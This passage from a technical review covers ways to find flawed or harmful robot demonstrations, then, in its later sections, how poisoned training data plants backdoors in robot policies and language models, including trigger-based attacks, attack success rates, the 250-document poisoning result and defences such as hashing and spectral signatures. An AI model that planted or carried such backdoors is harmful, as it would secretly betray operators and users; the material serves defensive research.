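This distance is misleading when more than one action is right. Suppose half the operators steer left (−1) around an obstacle and half steer right (+1), and the model predicts the mean, 0. Every correct demonstration then has an error of 1, while one that drives straight into the obstacle has an error of 0 and looks like the best in the set. A model that predicts a probability for each action avoids this mistake, but it still gives a low probability to a good route that only one operator took.

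Frames from the same recording are also far from independent. At 20 frames a second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If an engineer assigns frames to the four parts at random, the model will have trained on a neighbouring frame with the same wrong action, so its prediction is not truly held out. Even collections of separate documents have this problem. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) found that 35.2% of the test documents in a standard set of scanned pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The remedy for robot data is to hold out whole recordings, or all of one operator's recordings if that person may repeat a mistake.

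### Weighting whole demonstrations

Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, built a detector called BED that gives each demonstration a single weight. It trains a policy and the weights together, with no quality labels, to minimise

Σ wᵢ × (average squared action error in demonstration i) + k × (m × N − Σ wᵢ)²

N is the number of demonstrations, m is the share that the engineer expects to be good, and k sets how strongly the method enforces that share. Every weight starts at 0.5 and must stay between 0 and 1. The second term stops the method from minimising the loss by setting every weight to 0. Because the weights must add up to about m × N, the loss is lowest when the demonstrations that are hardest to predict get a weight near 0 and the rest get a weight near 1. BED can also penalise a demonstration whose path differs from the weighted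 average path. At the end, it rounds the weights and discards the demonstrations whose weight is 0.

The method assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones and resemble one another more than bad ones do. Sojib and Begum tested it on recordings with three kinds of error, made mostly by people who had never used a robot: the operator struggled but finished the task, failed by accident, or failed on purpose. In each test set, 20% of the demonstrations were bad. The last three columns give success rates for a policy with memory, where "mixed" means that the data include the accidental failures.

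| Task | Bad demonstrations | Missed: struggled | Missed: failed | Missed: deliberate | Success, mixed | Success, after BED | Success, all clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 71% | 90% | 99% |
| Can | 30 | 2 | 4 | 13 | 59% | 67% | 69% |
| Square | 20 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 23% | 52% | 57% |
| Drawer (real robot) | 14 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Spoon (real robot) | 20 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

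Over the five tasks, BED's recall was 92% for struggles, 86% for accidental failures and 74% for deliberate ones. Sojib and Begum explain the lower figure by the fact that an expert who deliberately throws the can away still moves like an expert until the throw. But deliberate failures did less harm than accidental ones on four of the five tasks, so the errors BED was worst at finding were not usually the most damaging on these tasks.

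The test was easier than a real screening job in two ways. First, Sojib and Begum set m to the correct value, 80%. Second, the good demonstrations came from experts, while the struggles and accidental failures came from novices, so BED may partly have learned to tell experts from novices. It could not use that difference to detect the deliberate failures on Can and Lift, because the same expert recorded both those and the good demonstrations. BED missed 13 of 30 deliberate failures on Can but none of 20 on Lift, so the evidence on how much the difference matters is mixed.

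A wrong value of m mostly causes BED to discard good demonstrations. If only 15 of 150 demonstrations are bad and the engineer asks BED to discard 60, at least 45 of those must be good. Sojib and Begum also tested BED on the Can task without a target, using only the consistency of actions and paths. BED missed five failures when the set contained 15, and at most one when it contained 30, 45 or 60. It wrongly discarded only two or three good demonstrations each time. This is encouraging for engineers who don't know what fraction of their demonstrations are bad, though the result comes from a single task and one kind of error.

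### Keeping the good parts

*Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) uses BED to find the good demonstrations, then scores each subtask of every demonstration against them. Like SCIZOR, it can discard part of a recording and keep the rest. On the real robot, a script divides recordings into subtasks using cues such as the gripper opening or the arm passing a certain height.

The score is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual something is relative to normal variation. Let z be the policy network's internal representation of one recorded step. Let μ and C be the mean and covariance of z for the same subtask in the good demonstrations. Then

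d = √((z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ))

With a single measurement, d is the number of standard deviations from the mean. A hand 4 cm off the mean path has a d of 2 where the standard deviation of good demonstrations is 2 cm, and a d of 8 where it is 0.5 cm. GiB averages d over each subtask and discards the subtasks with the highest averages, up to a number the engineer chooses.

In simulation, the training data mixed an expert's demonstrations with those of five people without technical backgrounds. Averaged across four tasks, policies succeeded 73% of the time when trained on GiB's selection, 71% when trained on BED's selection or on the data with known bad demonstrations removed by hand, and 65% when trained on all the data. The gap between GiB and BED is too small to be good evidence that GiB selects better.

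The gap was much wider on a real robot that put a piece of broccoli in a drawer and closed it. Two of the researchers recorded 40 good demonstrations and 20 with staged mistakes.

| Training data | Full-task success | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15% | 20 |
| Only the 40 good demonstrations | 15% | 20 |
| BED's selection | 45% | 40 |
| DemInf's selection | 40% | 40 |
| GiB's selection | 70% | 40 |

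The second row is puzzling because BED did three times better. BED can only keep or discard whole demonstrations, so if it worked perfectly it would select those same 40 and should do about as well. Perhaps it kept some flawed demonstrations that helped the policy, or perhaps success varies a lot between training runs. If success does vary that much, part of GiB's lead could also be luck.

Success on the simulated Square task also depended on how many subtasks GiB discarded, peaking at 40. Finding that number required training and running policies, which screening the data beforehand is supposed to avoid.

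### Written demonstrations for language models

Having several right actions is an extreme problem for written answers, since almost any question has many good ones. A clumsy but accurate sentence can have a higher loss than a fluent false one. Some methods therefore compare losses only between similar examples. *ReSURE* (2025) compares the loss on each turn of a conversation with a running average for turns at the same position. It flags turns whose loss is more than one standard deviation above that average and gives them less weight in training. If losses followed a bell curve, this threshold would flag about 16% of turns even in a set with no errors.

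Function calls are closer to ordinary labels, because the function and its arguments are often plainly right or wrong. *AutoDataBench* (2026) uses them to test whether a language model can clean data. It supplies about 40,000 examples of tool use, some with hidden errors in the arguments, function names, tool descriptions or the match between request and call. The model can filter or repair these examples and add new ones to build a training set of up to 16,000. The benchmark then fine-tunes a small model on that set and measures its accuracy. This shows whether the cleaning helped, but a good result doesn't prove that the language model found the errors, since it could have diluted them with new examples.

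Multiple-choice questions are even easier to check. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) used two large language models to look for wrong answers in benchmarks such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions. In its tests, a flagged answer was more likely to be wrong when the models were more confident. But two models can share a misconception, as two human reviewers can.

Checking where a trained model disagrees with the labels helps little when the errors follow a rule. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using one fixed rule to produce wrong answers for some of them. The training loss fell and settled while accuracy on those problems declined. Held-out predictions would probably not have exposed the errors either, because the model could learn the rule from the other wrong answers.

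### Rare but correct behaviour

The main objection to all these methods is that a model also gets rare correct examples wrong. For a robot, the most valuable of these are recoveries, which show how to get back on course after a mistake. Behaviour cloning particularly needs them because policies tend to drift when they run. Discarding them may therefore make the robot more fragile, even if the data is cleaner.

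GiB's results include a case like this. In one coffee-making demonstration, the operator mishandled the coffee pod and then nudged it upright so the robot could continue. The distance peaked at this correction, because few other recordings contained anything similar, and fell over the next 200 steps.

Language model researchers have the same disagreement about what such examples mean. ReSURE treats an unusually high loss as a sign of unreliable data. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) instead treats examples that a model persistently gets wrong as failures of learning, and it sorts them into five types and adjusts the training for each type rather than discarding them. Both interpretations must be right some of the time, and it is impossible to tell from the loss alone which one applies to a given example.

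The most dependable approach is for a person to review what the model flags. Suppose that 1,000 subtasks include 50 errors and 50 recoveries, and that a screen flags 45 of the errors, 40 of the recoveries and 18 of the other 900. Discarding all 103 flagged subtasks would remove 80% of the recoveries. A reviewer spending 15 seconds on each could check them in about 26 minutes, compared with more than four hours for the whole set. The reviewer would need to see what happened before and after each flagged moment, since a nudge on its own looks like fumbling. Reviewing only the flagged subtasks would not catch the five errors that the screen missed.

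A trusted set can help too, but only if it contains recoveries. If it consists of an expert's smoothest recordings, a screen based on it will flag every correction as abnormal. A collector could instead start some recordings with the object knocked over or the arm out of place, have the expert correct the problem, and count how many of these known good recoveries the screen flags. Neither BED nor GiB has been tested this way.

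Scoring by segment preserves more of the data, because one strange moment no longer means discarding the whole recording. Ideally, the screen would discard the mistake and keep the correction. GiB's segments are too coarse for that, since mishandling the pod and nudging it upright both seem to belong to the same subtask. Its script can also misplace the segment boundaries when an operator retries a failed step, which is a common way to recover.

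Sojib and colleagues suggest looking for stretches where the distance falls, as it did after the nudge. This might find many recoveries, but the distance could also fall when an arm drops its object and continues along the usual path without correcting anything.

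## Tracing a trained policy's failures back to particular demonstrations

Watching a trained policy fail gives an engineer information that the recorded demonstrations don't contain. The engineer can then ask how the policy's success rate would change if a particular demonstration had been left out of training. If the rate would rise, that demonstration was harmful, even if it looks smooth or typical.

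The direct way to find out whether a demonstration caused a failure is to remove it, retrain and test again, but this is far too slow. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning π0, a general-purpose robot model, for one task took about 15 hours on two graphics cards. One of the paper's datasets has 160 demonstrations, so retraining without each one in turn would take 100 days. Testing would take even longer. To measure a difference of one percentage point between two policies that each succeed about half the time, an engineer would have to run each policy roughly 20,000 times, and removing one demonstration in 160 may well change the success rate by less than one point.

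### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of leaving out an example without any retraining. For a policy with a single parameter, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Instead of removing the example, change its weight in training by a small amount ε. With n examples, removing one is the same as setting ε to −1/n.
2. Work out how the parameter moves. Training ends at the bottom of the loss curve, where the slope is zero. The changed weight adds a slope of ε × g at that point, where g is the gradient (the slope) of the example's own loss. The bottom therefore moves by −ε × g / H, where H is the curvature, or how sharply the loss rises on either side.
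3. Multiply that movement by G, the rate at which the outcome changes as the parameter moves.

Putting these together,

effect of leaving the example out ≈ (1/n) × G × (1/H) × g

Suppose the parameter θ is the distance in millimetres that an arm moves before releasing an object. The right distance is 10 mm, and five operators record 9, 10, 10, 11 and 20. Under squared loss, the policy learns the mean, 12. An example with recorded distance a has a gradient of 2(θ − a), and the curvature is 2. Suppose also that each millimetre of overshoot lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points, so G is −5. For the 20 mm recording, g is −16 and the estimate is (1/5) × (−5) × (1/2) × (−16), or +8 points.

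| Recorded distance | Gradient of its loss | Estimated effect of removal | Actual effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mm | 6 | −3 points | −3.75 points |
| 10 mm (each of two) | 4 | −2 points | −2.5 points |
| 11 mm | 2 | −1 point | −1.25 points |
| 20 mm | −16 | +8 points | +10 points |

The estimates are 20% too small because removing one example in five is a large change. With 100 examples, the same calculation would be off by only 1%. The ranking is still correct, and it clearly separates the bad recording from the others.

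The 9 mm recording is the most valuable in the table because it does the most to offset the 20 mm mistake, even though the two 10 mm recordings are more accurate. Influence measures how useful a demonstration is in a particular dataset, not whether it is correct.

G and g are lists with one number per parameter, and H is a square table. For a policy with ten million parameters, that table would have 100 trillion entries. Agia and colleagues therefore compress each gradient to 4,000 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves how gradients compare with one another, and approximate the curvature from the compressed gradients. The derivation also assumes that training stopped exactly at a minimum of the loss, which is seldom true of a large network. In practice, the formula gives a rough ranking, and only tests can show whether it is accurate.

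### From actions to successes and failures

The engineer still has to choose which outcome to trace. Prediction loss on held-out demonstrations is the easiest choice, but it is no more reliable for judging individual demonstrations than for judging whole policies. Agia and colleagues ranked demonstrations by the policy's loss and got poor results. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) gave less weight to high-loss demonstrations. This helped on one simulated task but not on another, where success was 79% with the weights and 80% without them.

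CUPID, the method that Agia and colleagues propose, traces the success rate itself. This creates a difficulty, because the success rate depends on friction, weight and everything else in the room, and nobody can write down how it changes with the policy's parameters. A standard result from reinforcement learning gets around this. Let each rollout (one run of the trained policy) have a return R of +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Then

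gradient of the expected return = average over rollouts of R × Σ ∇ log π(a′ | s′)

where the sum runs over the situations s′ and actions a′ in the rollout. Physics drops out of the formula because changing the parameters changes which actions the policy chooses, but not how the world responds to them. The engineer needs only the policy, a set of rollouts and a note of which ones succeeded.

Substituting this for G splits the problem into small pieces. Each piece is an action influence: how much more likely a rollout's action would become if training gave extra weight to one recorded step. A demonstration's score is then

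score = average over rollouts of R × (sum of the action influences of its steps on the rollout's steps)

Suppose a demonstration's action influences add up to +3 on one successful rollout, +1 on another and +8 on a failed one. Its score is (3 + 1 − 8) / 3, or about −1.3, which is negative because the demonstration encouraged the failure more than the two successes combined. The sum has a term for every recorded step, so long demonstrations tend to have scores further from zero. This is reasonable because they also have more weight in training.

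To filter a dataset, the engineer removes the k demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrains the policy. CUPID does not give a value for k. The engineer can also score newly collected demonstrations in the same way and add those with the highest scores to the dataset.

Agia and colleagues mostly used diffusion policies, for which the log-probability of an action is hard to compute. They tried the obvious substitute, the training loss, but the demonstrations with the most influence seldom resembled the rollout steps they had supposedly influenced. They instead used the size of the noise that the network predicts, which earlier work on image generators had found to track the effect of removing examples more closely. This choice is based more on empirical results than on the derivation.

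### What CUPID found

In one test, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In 80 of the 120 demonstrations, the operator slid the bin into place, and in the other 40 the operator picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but was not visible to the cameras. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After curation with CUPID, the success rate rose to between 84% and 88%, about as high as when the researchers used their own knowledge of which method was more reliable.

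The formula doesn't fully explain this result. If a policy always fails, a tiny change to its parameters leaves it failing, so the true derivative of its success rate is zero and every demonstration's score should be about zero. The scores were probably informative because of the substitute for the log-probability, whose gradients need not cancel out as the log-probability's do. If so, the ranking reflected which demonstrations had done most to make the policy slide the bin.

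Another test involved a spurious correlation, a feature that accompanies the right action in the data but isn't the reason for it. The robot had to take a book from a shelf. The operator pulled the book out horizontally if it stood alone, and vertically if another book lay on top, so that the upper one would not fall.

| Scene | Background | Correct pull | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
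| Book with another on top | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Book with another on top | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

Three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background show a horizontal pull, so a policy can do fairly well on these data by using the background and ignoring the books. In tests against a white background, the original policy often pulled horizontally when there was a book on top, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 rollouts (44%). CUPID gave low scores to horizontal pulls against white, and the policy trained on the filtered set succeeded in 21 of 25 (84%). The gap is too large to attribute to chance in the rollouts, although another round of training might have given somewhat different figures.

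DemInf, which scores predictable actions higher, helped little on either task. It gave the pick-and-place demonstrations low scores because they vary more than slides do, and it scored horizontal pulls higher because they vary less. It did better on a task where the robot had to tie a rope around a cleat, for which the dataset deliberately mixed clean and hesitant recordings. CUPID improved success on that task by 38%, averaged over filtering old data and selecting new data.

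The robomimic results are less dramatic. Agia and colleagues began with subsets of 300 recordings per task by operators of mixed skill, and scored them using 100 rollouts. DemInf kept the recordings with the best operator ratings, but policies trained on the recordings CUPID selected performed as well as or better than those trained on DemInf's selection. Curation clearly helped on Transport. About 15% of the data was enough for the best performance on Lift, the easiest task, but removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on Square. This agrees with the small or absent gains on Square from filtering by smoothness and by DemInf, and suggests that even clumsy recordings are useful for training on that task. Agia and colleagues suspect that curation is most useful on complex tasks that require precision, though three simulated tasks are not many to generalise from.

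Averaging CUPID's ranking with a quality score that penalises demonstrations containing extreme action influences gave the best policies on robomimic and the rope task. On the bin and bookshelf tasks, the combination did much worse than CUPID alone because it also favoured the less variable movement. An engineer would therefore need to know whether sloppiness is the main problem in the data before using the combination.

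Filtering the demonstrations with a small diffusion policy also improved π0 after fine-tuning, on both the rope and bin tasks. This is useful because scoring with a small policy takes much less computation than scoring with π0. It also shows that a model trained on a lot of other robot data doesn't automatically ignore poor demonstrations.

Every demonstration in these experiments completed its task, which is the most important fact for anyone looking for errors. The operators who slid the bin did nothing wrong, and pulling horizontally was the correct response to a book standing alone. A low score is evidence that a demonstration hurts this policy under these test conditions, but it would be a poor reason to dismiss the operator who recorded it.

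*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents the technique as a tool for diagnosis as well as filtering, and diagnosis may be the better use here. A reviewer can watch the demonstrations that most influenced a failure and decide whether they contain a mistake or the dataset lacks something. In the bookshelf example, a collector could record more demonstrations with stacked books against a white wall instead of deleting 30 or 40 good ones.

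### Learning from outcomes without influence

Chen and colleagues also start from rollouts, but their method, Demo-SCORE, needs no gradients from the policy. It has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving several versions along the way.
2. Run each version and note which rollouts succeed.
3. Train small classifiers to predict, from a single situation, whether it came from a successful rollout. Each classifier learns from one version's rollouts, and the engineer keeps the classifier that does best on rollouts from the final version.
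4. Apply it to every situation in each demonstration, average the predicted chance of success, and discard demonstrations that fall below the classifier's average on its own training rollouts.

Demo-SCORE is based on the idea that some methods work for a person but not for a robot copying them. When the robot had to pick a strawberry from a crowded plate, Demo-SCORE tended to discard demonstrations that approached from above and keep those that approached from the side. A human reviewer would have had little reason to object to either. Filtering raised the success rate by almost 30 percentage points on average across four real tasks, with 30 trials per policy. In a simulated task with a square peg, where the data mixed demonstrations from a skilled person and scripted controllers, the success rate rose from 80% to 94%.

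Without the comparison between versions of the policy, success on the peg task fell to 88.5%, probably because a classifier trained on one version's rollouts learns quirks of that version. Cutting the number of rollouts from 400 to 80 had a smaller effect, lowering success to 92%. When Chen and colleagues tried a classifier that reads whole rollouts, they gave it only the first 100 steps, because recording length predicted success better than the choice of method did.

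Demo-SCORE needs both successful and failed rollouts, so it could not score the bin demonstrations. The bookshelf task had plenty of both, but the failures happened when a book was on top. A classifier can separate these rollouts by detecting the upper book, and it will then give low scores to the demonstrations that show how to handle that book. Filtering with those scores would leave the policy with even fewer examples of the vertical pull.

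That objection is sound in principle, but the experimental comparison was somewhat unfair to Demo-SCORE. Agia and colleagues used their own implementation of it, and for the real robot they used 25 rollouts from a single version of the policy, so they could not run the check across versions that Chen and colleagues had found important.

### Using good demonstrations instead of rollouts

A trusted set of demonstrations makes it possible to trace influence without running the robot. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) scores a training demonstration by how much it would help the policy predict the trusted ones. The method leaves out the curvature and scales every gradient to length 1, so it compares two steps by how closely their gradients point in the same direction. If the directions match, training on one step also improves the prediction of the other.

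Each recorded step gets the score of its best match in the trusted set, and a demonstration's score is the average over its steps. Lee and colleagues use the best match because most trusted steps are irrelevant to any given recorded step. For example, a step that shows how to grasp a banana has little bearing on how to put it down. On a banana-grasping task, averaging over the whole trusted set instead selected demonstrations less accurately and produced a worse policy.

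Most of their tests include demonstrations that failed outright, so they test error detection more directly than CUPID's do. One test uses robomimic's paired set of placed and thrown cans, on which every motion score had failed. With ten good demonstrations as the trusted set, 99.4% of the steps the method kept came from successes. A policy trained on those steps succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best other method tested.

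Lee and colleagues gave the method some help, though. They cut the reach towards the can out of the trusted demonstrations because good and bad recordings share it, and an engineer can only do that after learning where the bad ones go wrong. They also kept as many demonstrations as there were successes. The banana task was harder, with 60 good recordings and 40 in which the gripper missed the right spot. Of the steps kept, 83.6% came from good recordings. If whole recordings followed the same proportion, the 60 kept would include about 10 bad ones, so the filter would have removed about 30 of the 40.

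A low score can also mean that a demonstration is irrelevant. In another experiment, the training data showed a robot moving a peach, a mango, a snack and some gum, and the trusted set showed it moving a banana. None of the demonstrations was a failure, but training on the better-scoring half gave a much better policy for moving the banana. So the trusted set needs to include recoveries here too.

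Lee and colleagues did not test their method against CUPID or Demo-SCORE, so there is no direct evidence about which finds bad demonstrations best. The three methods' requirements differ enough that the choice will often depend on which ones an engineer can meet.

| Method | What it needs | What it ranks by | Where it is likely to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID | Rollouts with known outcomes, and the policy's gradients | Estimated effect on success | Failures that testing never produces |
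| Demo-SCORE | Both successful and failed rollouts, preferably from several versions of the policy | Resemblance to successful rollouts | Features that accompany failure but do not cause it |
| Quality over Quantity | A trusted set, and the policy's gradients | Similarity to the trusted set in what it teaches the policy | Good behaviour that the trusted set lacks |

Rollouts can also serve as the trusted set. For a cabinet-opening task, Lee and colleagues ran the policy 20 times, scored each demonstration against the five successes, and subtracted its score against the 15 failures. Training on the filtered data produced a better policy than training on the full set. This scoring is close to CUPID's use of returns, except that it emphasizes the best match.

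### Noise, cost and interactions

CUPID's scores are noisy because they are averages over a limited number of rollouts, each counted as +1 or −1. Quadrupling the number of rollouts would only halve the noise, but a filter needs only a rough ranking. On Lift and Square, the results settled with 25 to 50 rollouts, and on Transport with 50 to 100. Agia and colleagues measured the average operator rating of the demonstrations kept, which can settle while individual demonstrations are still changing rank. A reviewer who plans to act on a single demonstration's score should therefore want more rollouts than these figures suggest.

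Computing the scores takes about as long as training the policy, which becomes a serious problem with large models. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to π0, with 2,500 demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks. The standard calculation would have taken about 8,055 GPU hours. Xu and colleagues cut this to about 26 by compressing gradients before assembling them in full and by keeping only the main directions of the curvature. Running physical robots remains expensive, which they name as a limitation of their method.

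Their results also show that the benefit can be modest when the data are fairly clean. Removing half of the simulated demonstrations left success at 43.4% under standard conditions and raised it from 15.4% to 17.3% when the scenes varied. On six real tasks, success was 60% with the full set, 68% after removing a third of the demonstrations by score, and 50% after removing a third at random. With 150 trials per policy, the 8-point gain over the full set could be chance, but the 18-point gain over random removal probably is not. The scores were thus good at finding demonstrations the policy could do without, but the results are weaker evidence that those demonstrations were harmful.

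Another weakness comes from scoring each demonstration separately. In the release-distance example, the 9 mm recording is valuable only because it offsets the 20 mm one, so it loses that value once the 20 mm recording is removed. An engineer who removes demonstrations in bulk relies on scores computed while all of them were still in the dataset. Agia and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to matter more for large selections.

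*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same weakness when choosing simulated demonstrations to supplement a real robot's data. It keeps each demonstration's separate effects on successful rollouts instead of just their sum. It then picks demonstrations one at a time, giving extra credit for effects that the ones already chosen do not cover. Suppose demonstrations A and B each add 6 to the first of three successful rollouts and nothing to the others, while C adds 5 to the second. Ranking by totals puts A and B first, although B mostly repeats A, whereas TUCO may choose C ahead of B. On three real tasks, Zhu and colleagues report success rates 35 to 80 points higher than with the full pool of simulated demonstrations. They were looking for useful simulated data, and nobody seems to have tried the idea on human recordings with known errors.

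A failure that never occurs in testing can't be traced, however much computation is used. If a mistake causes the policy to fail in 2% of runs, there is a 60% chance that 25 rollouts will include no such failure, and a 13% chance that 100 will include none. The test conditions matter just as much. If the researchers had not changed the weight in the recycling bin, sliding would probably have worked, and CUPID would have had no basis for rating those demonstrations lower. Rollouts chosen to resemble the demonstrations are therefore the least likely to expose flaws in them. A backdoor is the extreme case, because it causes no failure to trace until its trigger appears.

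## Searching for deliberately planted examples

An attacker can plant demonstrations that pass the usual checks, such as ones that are smooth, successful and consistent with everyone else's. The trained system also performs its task normally until the attacker's chosen signal (the trigger) appears, so its success rate before then does not reveal the attack.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the observations and leaves the demonstrated actions unchanged, so checking the actions by hand or against a model's predictions reveals nothing wrong. Comparing actions with predictions can also miss planted examples whose actions were changed, because these examples usually share one consistent pattern, which a model learns more easily than scattered mistakes. A model trained on some of these recordings can then predict the actions in a held-out one.

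Spot checks are unlikely to help much. If 5 of 500 demonstrations are planted, a reviewer who watches 50 at random has a 41% chance of seeing at least one, and may not recognise it as planted.

### How little planted data is enough

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests clean-label poisoning on a simulated car race. The policy sees the track as a small image and chooses among five actions, including accelerating. The demonstrations came from a trained agent, not from people. The researchers added a tiny coloured patch to 5% of the images in which the agent accelerated, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, and changed no actions.

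Policies trained on these data accelerated almost every time the patch appeared. In a second test, they did so 96.45% of the time, compared with 30.80% for policies trained on clean data. Without the patch, the poisoned policies earned an average reward of 839, compared with 841 for the clean policies. Reward stayed close to normal until more than 70% of the acceleration images carried the patch, so an engineer who checked only reward would have missed poisoning far heavier than the attacker needed.

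Researchers have since planted backdoors in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered 4% of the demonstrations for three such models. In simulation, when the trigger was present, the robot completed a different task chosen by the attacker 58.4% of the time on average. On a real arm, tested with one of the models, the rate was 50%.

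In *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the arm's starting position. With 10% of the demonstrations poisoned, roughly 90% or more of the triggered trials failed for every combination of five models and five real tasks. Making the robot fail is easier than making it do something specific. Some of those trials would have failed anyway, since the clean policies failed up to 20% of the time.

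In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the demonstrations and got a robot model to complete the attacker's task 86.4% of the time. The table compares their attack with two earlier ones on the same simulated tasks, also with 1% of demonstrations poisoned.

| Attack | Attacker's task completed, with trigger | Instructed task failed, with trigger | Instructed task completed, no trigger |
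|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.6% | 97.6% |
| GoBA | 7.6% | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| Li and colleagues' attack, adapted | 14.8% | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 86.4% | 96.2% | 95.2% |

GoBA's trigger made the robot fail its instructed task more than nine times in ten, although the attack looks weak if judged only by how often the robot completed the attacker's task. A defender assessing a robot's safety should therefore consider both rates.

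The 86.4% figure probably overstates what someone could achieve by contributing demonstrations alone. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the model and carries out the fine-tuning. This attacker is more like someone publishing a poisoned model than an operator slipping a few recordings into a collection. With a trigger not tuned to the model, success fell to 20.4%, even though the attacker still controlled the training.

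In a test on a real robot arm, each task had 2 planted and 200 clean demonstrations. The robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered trials and failed the instructed task in 72. It also failed 32 of 80 trials without the trigger, so the attack did not cause all 72 failures.

### The 250-document result

Language models learn from so much text that an attacker who had to poison a fixed percentage of it would need to write a great deal. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack requires a fixed percentage. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text.

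The backdoor was meant to make the model produce random gibberish after a particular phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

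The contamination rate is a poor measure of the risk from planted examples. The rate matters for careless errors, such as opening the gripper too early, because good demonstrations of the same moment push the policy back towards the right action. But clean text seldom contains the trigger, so even a large amount of it probably does little to correct the model.

In a smaller experiment that is closer to learning from demonstrations, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that included planted examples. Each planted example contained a harmful request followed by a trigger, and an answer that complied. Whether the attack worked again depended mostly on the number of planted examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. Without the trigger,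 the models still refused harmful requests.

Anthropic cautions in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing code with hidden flaws. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the early training text would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

The planted documents were also easy to recognise, since each ended in several hundred random tokens. A filter that discards highly improbable text would probably have removed them, but random spot checks would likely have missed them. If clean documents were about as long as the planted ones, the largest training set would contain roughly 155 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of them would have a 1.6% chance of finding a planted one.

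Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the planted examples before the defender inspects the data and the model. This is a fair point if the defender has the data, but someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't. The attacker can also try every published detection method before choosing which examples to plant, so each method should be tested against an attacker who has done this.

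### Where each example came from

One of the simplest defences is to check whether recordings have changed since they arrived, which doesn't require looking for triggers. When a recording arrives, the collector can compute its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Recomputing the hashes before training and comparing them with the stored ones reveals any later alterations. This would catch the attack in the racing experiment however well the patch was hidden, because the attacker edits a finished dataset. It assumes that the attacker cannot also replace the stored hashes.

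A hash cannot reveal behaviour that a contributor planted in the original recording, so the collector also needs to know who supplied each recording. If reviewers confirm that one recording is planted, they can then set aside everything else from the same person, account or device. The collector can also limit how much any one contributor supplies. The 250-document result is a reason to state that limit as a number rather than a percentage, because 1% of a growing dataset is a growing number of recordings. People buy and sell accounts for AI training work, which weakens both measures because one attacker could contribute under several names.

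Collectors can also check whether a recording is consistent with itself. The attack by Guo and colleagues pairs recordings of real tasks with actions that did not produce the recorded movement. A script that compares each recorded action with the arm's next position should find these recordings. The researchers tried three defences, but not this one. An attacker who knew about the check could physically perform the bad motion, which takes more work but produces a consistent recording.

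Deduplication, the removal of repeated examples, helps when an attacker adds altered copies of existing recordings, because each copy will be almost identical to its original except for the trigger or the action. Looking at these pairs before deleting anything is worthwhile, since a script that keeps one of each pair at random will keep the planted copy half the time. Deduplication finds nothing if the attacker replaces the originals or records new demonstrations. The real-robot test by Huang and colleagues used only two new demonstrations per task.

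These checks have no general precision or recall, because their success depends on how the attacker gained access. They are still worth doing first, since they work the same way whatever the trigger looks like.

### Spectral signatures

Other methods look for signs of planted examples inside a trained network. Before a network outputs a label, it turns the input into a list of numbers called a representation. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) builds on the observation that a trigger is a very reliable clue to the label the attacker wants. Training therefore tends to make the trigger prominent in the representation, even if it is barely noticeable in the image.

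The method works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label, and record each one's representation, R(x).
3. Subtract the average representation, R̄, from each.
4. Find the direction v, with length 1, along which the results vary most. (This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has R(x) − R̄ as its rows.)
5. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
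6. Discard the examples with the highest scores, repeat for every other label, and retrain.

Suppose ten frames from a driving dataset carry the label "accelerate", two of them are planted, and each representation has only two numbers.

| Frames | Representation | After subtracting the average, (0, 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clean | (1, 1) or (−1, 1) | (1, 0) or (−1, 0) | 0 |
| 4 clean | (1, −1) or (−1, −1) | (1, −2) or (−1, −2) | 4 |
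| 2 planted | (0, 5) | (0, 4) | 16 |

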